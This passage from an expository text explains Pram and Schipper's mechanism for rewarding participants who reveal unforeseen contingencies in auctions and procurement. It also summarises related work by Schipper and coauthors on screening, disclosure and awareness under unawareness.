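The first two parts are the usual VCG payment. The term yᵢ depends only on the others' final reports and the final level of awareness, so participant i cannot change it by misreporting her values at that level. The new part, aᵢ, rewards a participant who reaches the final pooled level before anyone else, and the others share its cost equally. If several participants reach that level first at the same time, or it emerges only from combining their reports, nobody receives a reward. The two contractors above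 therefore receive none.

The reward is at least as large as the most a participant could gain by pretending to be less aware. In the auction, bidder 1 could gain 1 by keeping quiet, so his reward is 1. Bidder 2 discovers that her value is 3 and wins. She pays the usual second price of 2, plus 1 to bidder 1. He gains 1 whether or not he speaks, so he no longer has a reason to stay silent. In their closing tally, Pram and Schipper omit the reward from bidder 2's payment and give the organizer's surplus as 1, but by their formula it is 2.

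The argument for truthfulness treats two kinds of misreport separately. If a participant reports all her awareness but misstates her values, she cannot gain, for the same reason as in an ordinary VCG mechanism. If she hides awareness that nobody else reveals, she loses a reward at least as large as her gain. If somebody else does reveal it, hiding it achieves nothing. She cannot report more awareness than she has, because she cannot describe something she has not conceived of, so the payments only have to discourage her from reporting less.

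### Why truth-telling has to be conditionally dominant

Bidder 2 cannot choose a dominant strategy for the whole mechanism in advance, because she is not yet aware of the information set where she will elaborate her report.

Pram and Schipper therefore use *conditional dominance*. If a participant has reported truthfully up to some information set, continuing to do so must give her at least as much as any other continuation, whatever the others' actions and values are, as far as she can conceive of them. She checks this again each time her awareness grows. Their main theorem is that truthful reporting meets this condition and leads to the efficient outcome at the pooled level of awareness.

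Schipper links this condition to his result that even weak dominance must take account of the awareness contained in information sets. The condition also involves no probabilities, so the modeller does not have to specify how participants revise their beliefs after a discovery.

### Deficits, regret and procurement

The other participants pay each participant's reward, so the rewards sum to zero. With suitable VCG payments, the mechanism so designed never runs a deficit. Pram and Schipper conclude that unforeseen contingencies do not by themselves excuse cost overruns.

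A participant may still regret joining. If bidder 2's value had turned out to be 2.5 instead of 3, she would have won, paid the same total of 3 and lost 0.5. She could not have foreseen this when she joined, because she did not expect to discover anything or pay a reward. If she had suspected that she was unaware of something, she might have refused to join.

In procurement, Pram and Schipper avoid this problem by having the buyer pay the rewards. The supplier with the lowest final bid gets the contract at the second-lowest price, and no supplier can lose by taking part.

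Pram and Schipper's model assumes that participants know their new values as soon as they become aware of something. In practice, a contractor who has just heard about a possible bomb may have to pay for a survey before she can estimate the cost. They also leave open how an organizer should design the mechanism to maximize her own revenue instead of efficiency.

### When nobody pays for awareness

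In Francetich and Schipper (2025), *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, a buyer offers a menu of contracts to a single contractor. She does not know his costs and is unaware of some of the costs he might have. He can tell her about these before she writes the menu, but she does not pay him for doing so. If he tells her, she has to consider why.

Whether contractors tell the buyer about costs she has overlooked depends on which costs those are. If she is unaware only of high costs, every contractor with such costs tells her about them, since otherwise she would offer him nothing acceptable. When there are three possible costs and she has overlooked the highest, contractors with the other two also want to mention it, because they look better by comparison and earn more. With more than three possible costs, a low-cost contractor may not want to mention the higher ones,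 because the buyer may then concentrate on them and no longer offer a contract designed for him.

If the buyer is unaware only of low costs, no contractor tells her about them. Suppose she thinks that every contractor has a cost of at least 2 per unit. A contractor whose cost is 1 profits from her mistake, and one whose cost is 2 would look expensive if she knew that lower costs were possible. Neither gains by telling her, although knowing would let her pay less.

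The model uses a cautious form of rationalizability with restrictions on beliefs. One restriction, *reverse Bayesianism*, limits how the buyer revises her beliefs after a discovery. If she thought one cost was twice as likely as another, she still thinks so after learning of a third, unless the contractor's decision to speak rules out one of the first two.

Li and Schipper (2024) studied the opposite situation, in which a seller knows everything relevant and can make bidders aware of more features of an object before a second-price auction with an entry fee. According to Pram and Schipper, the best fee captures an "unawareness rent", because unaware bidders misjudge both their chance of winning and the price they would pay.
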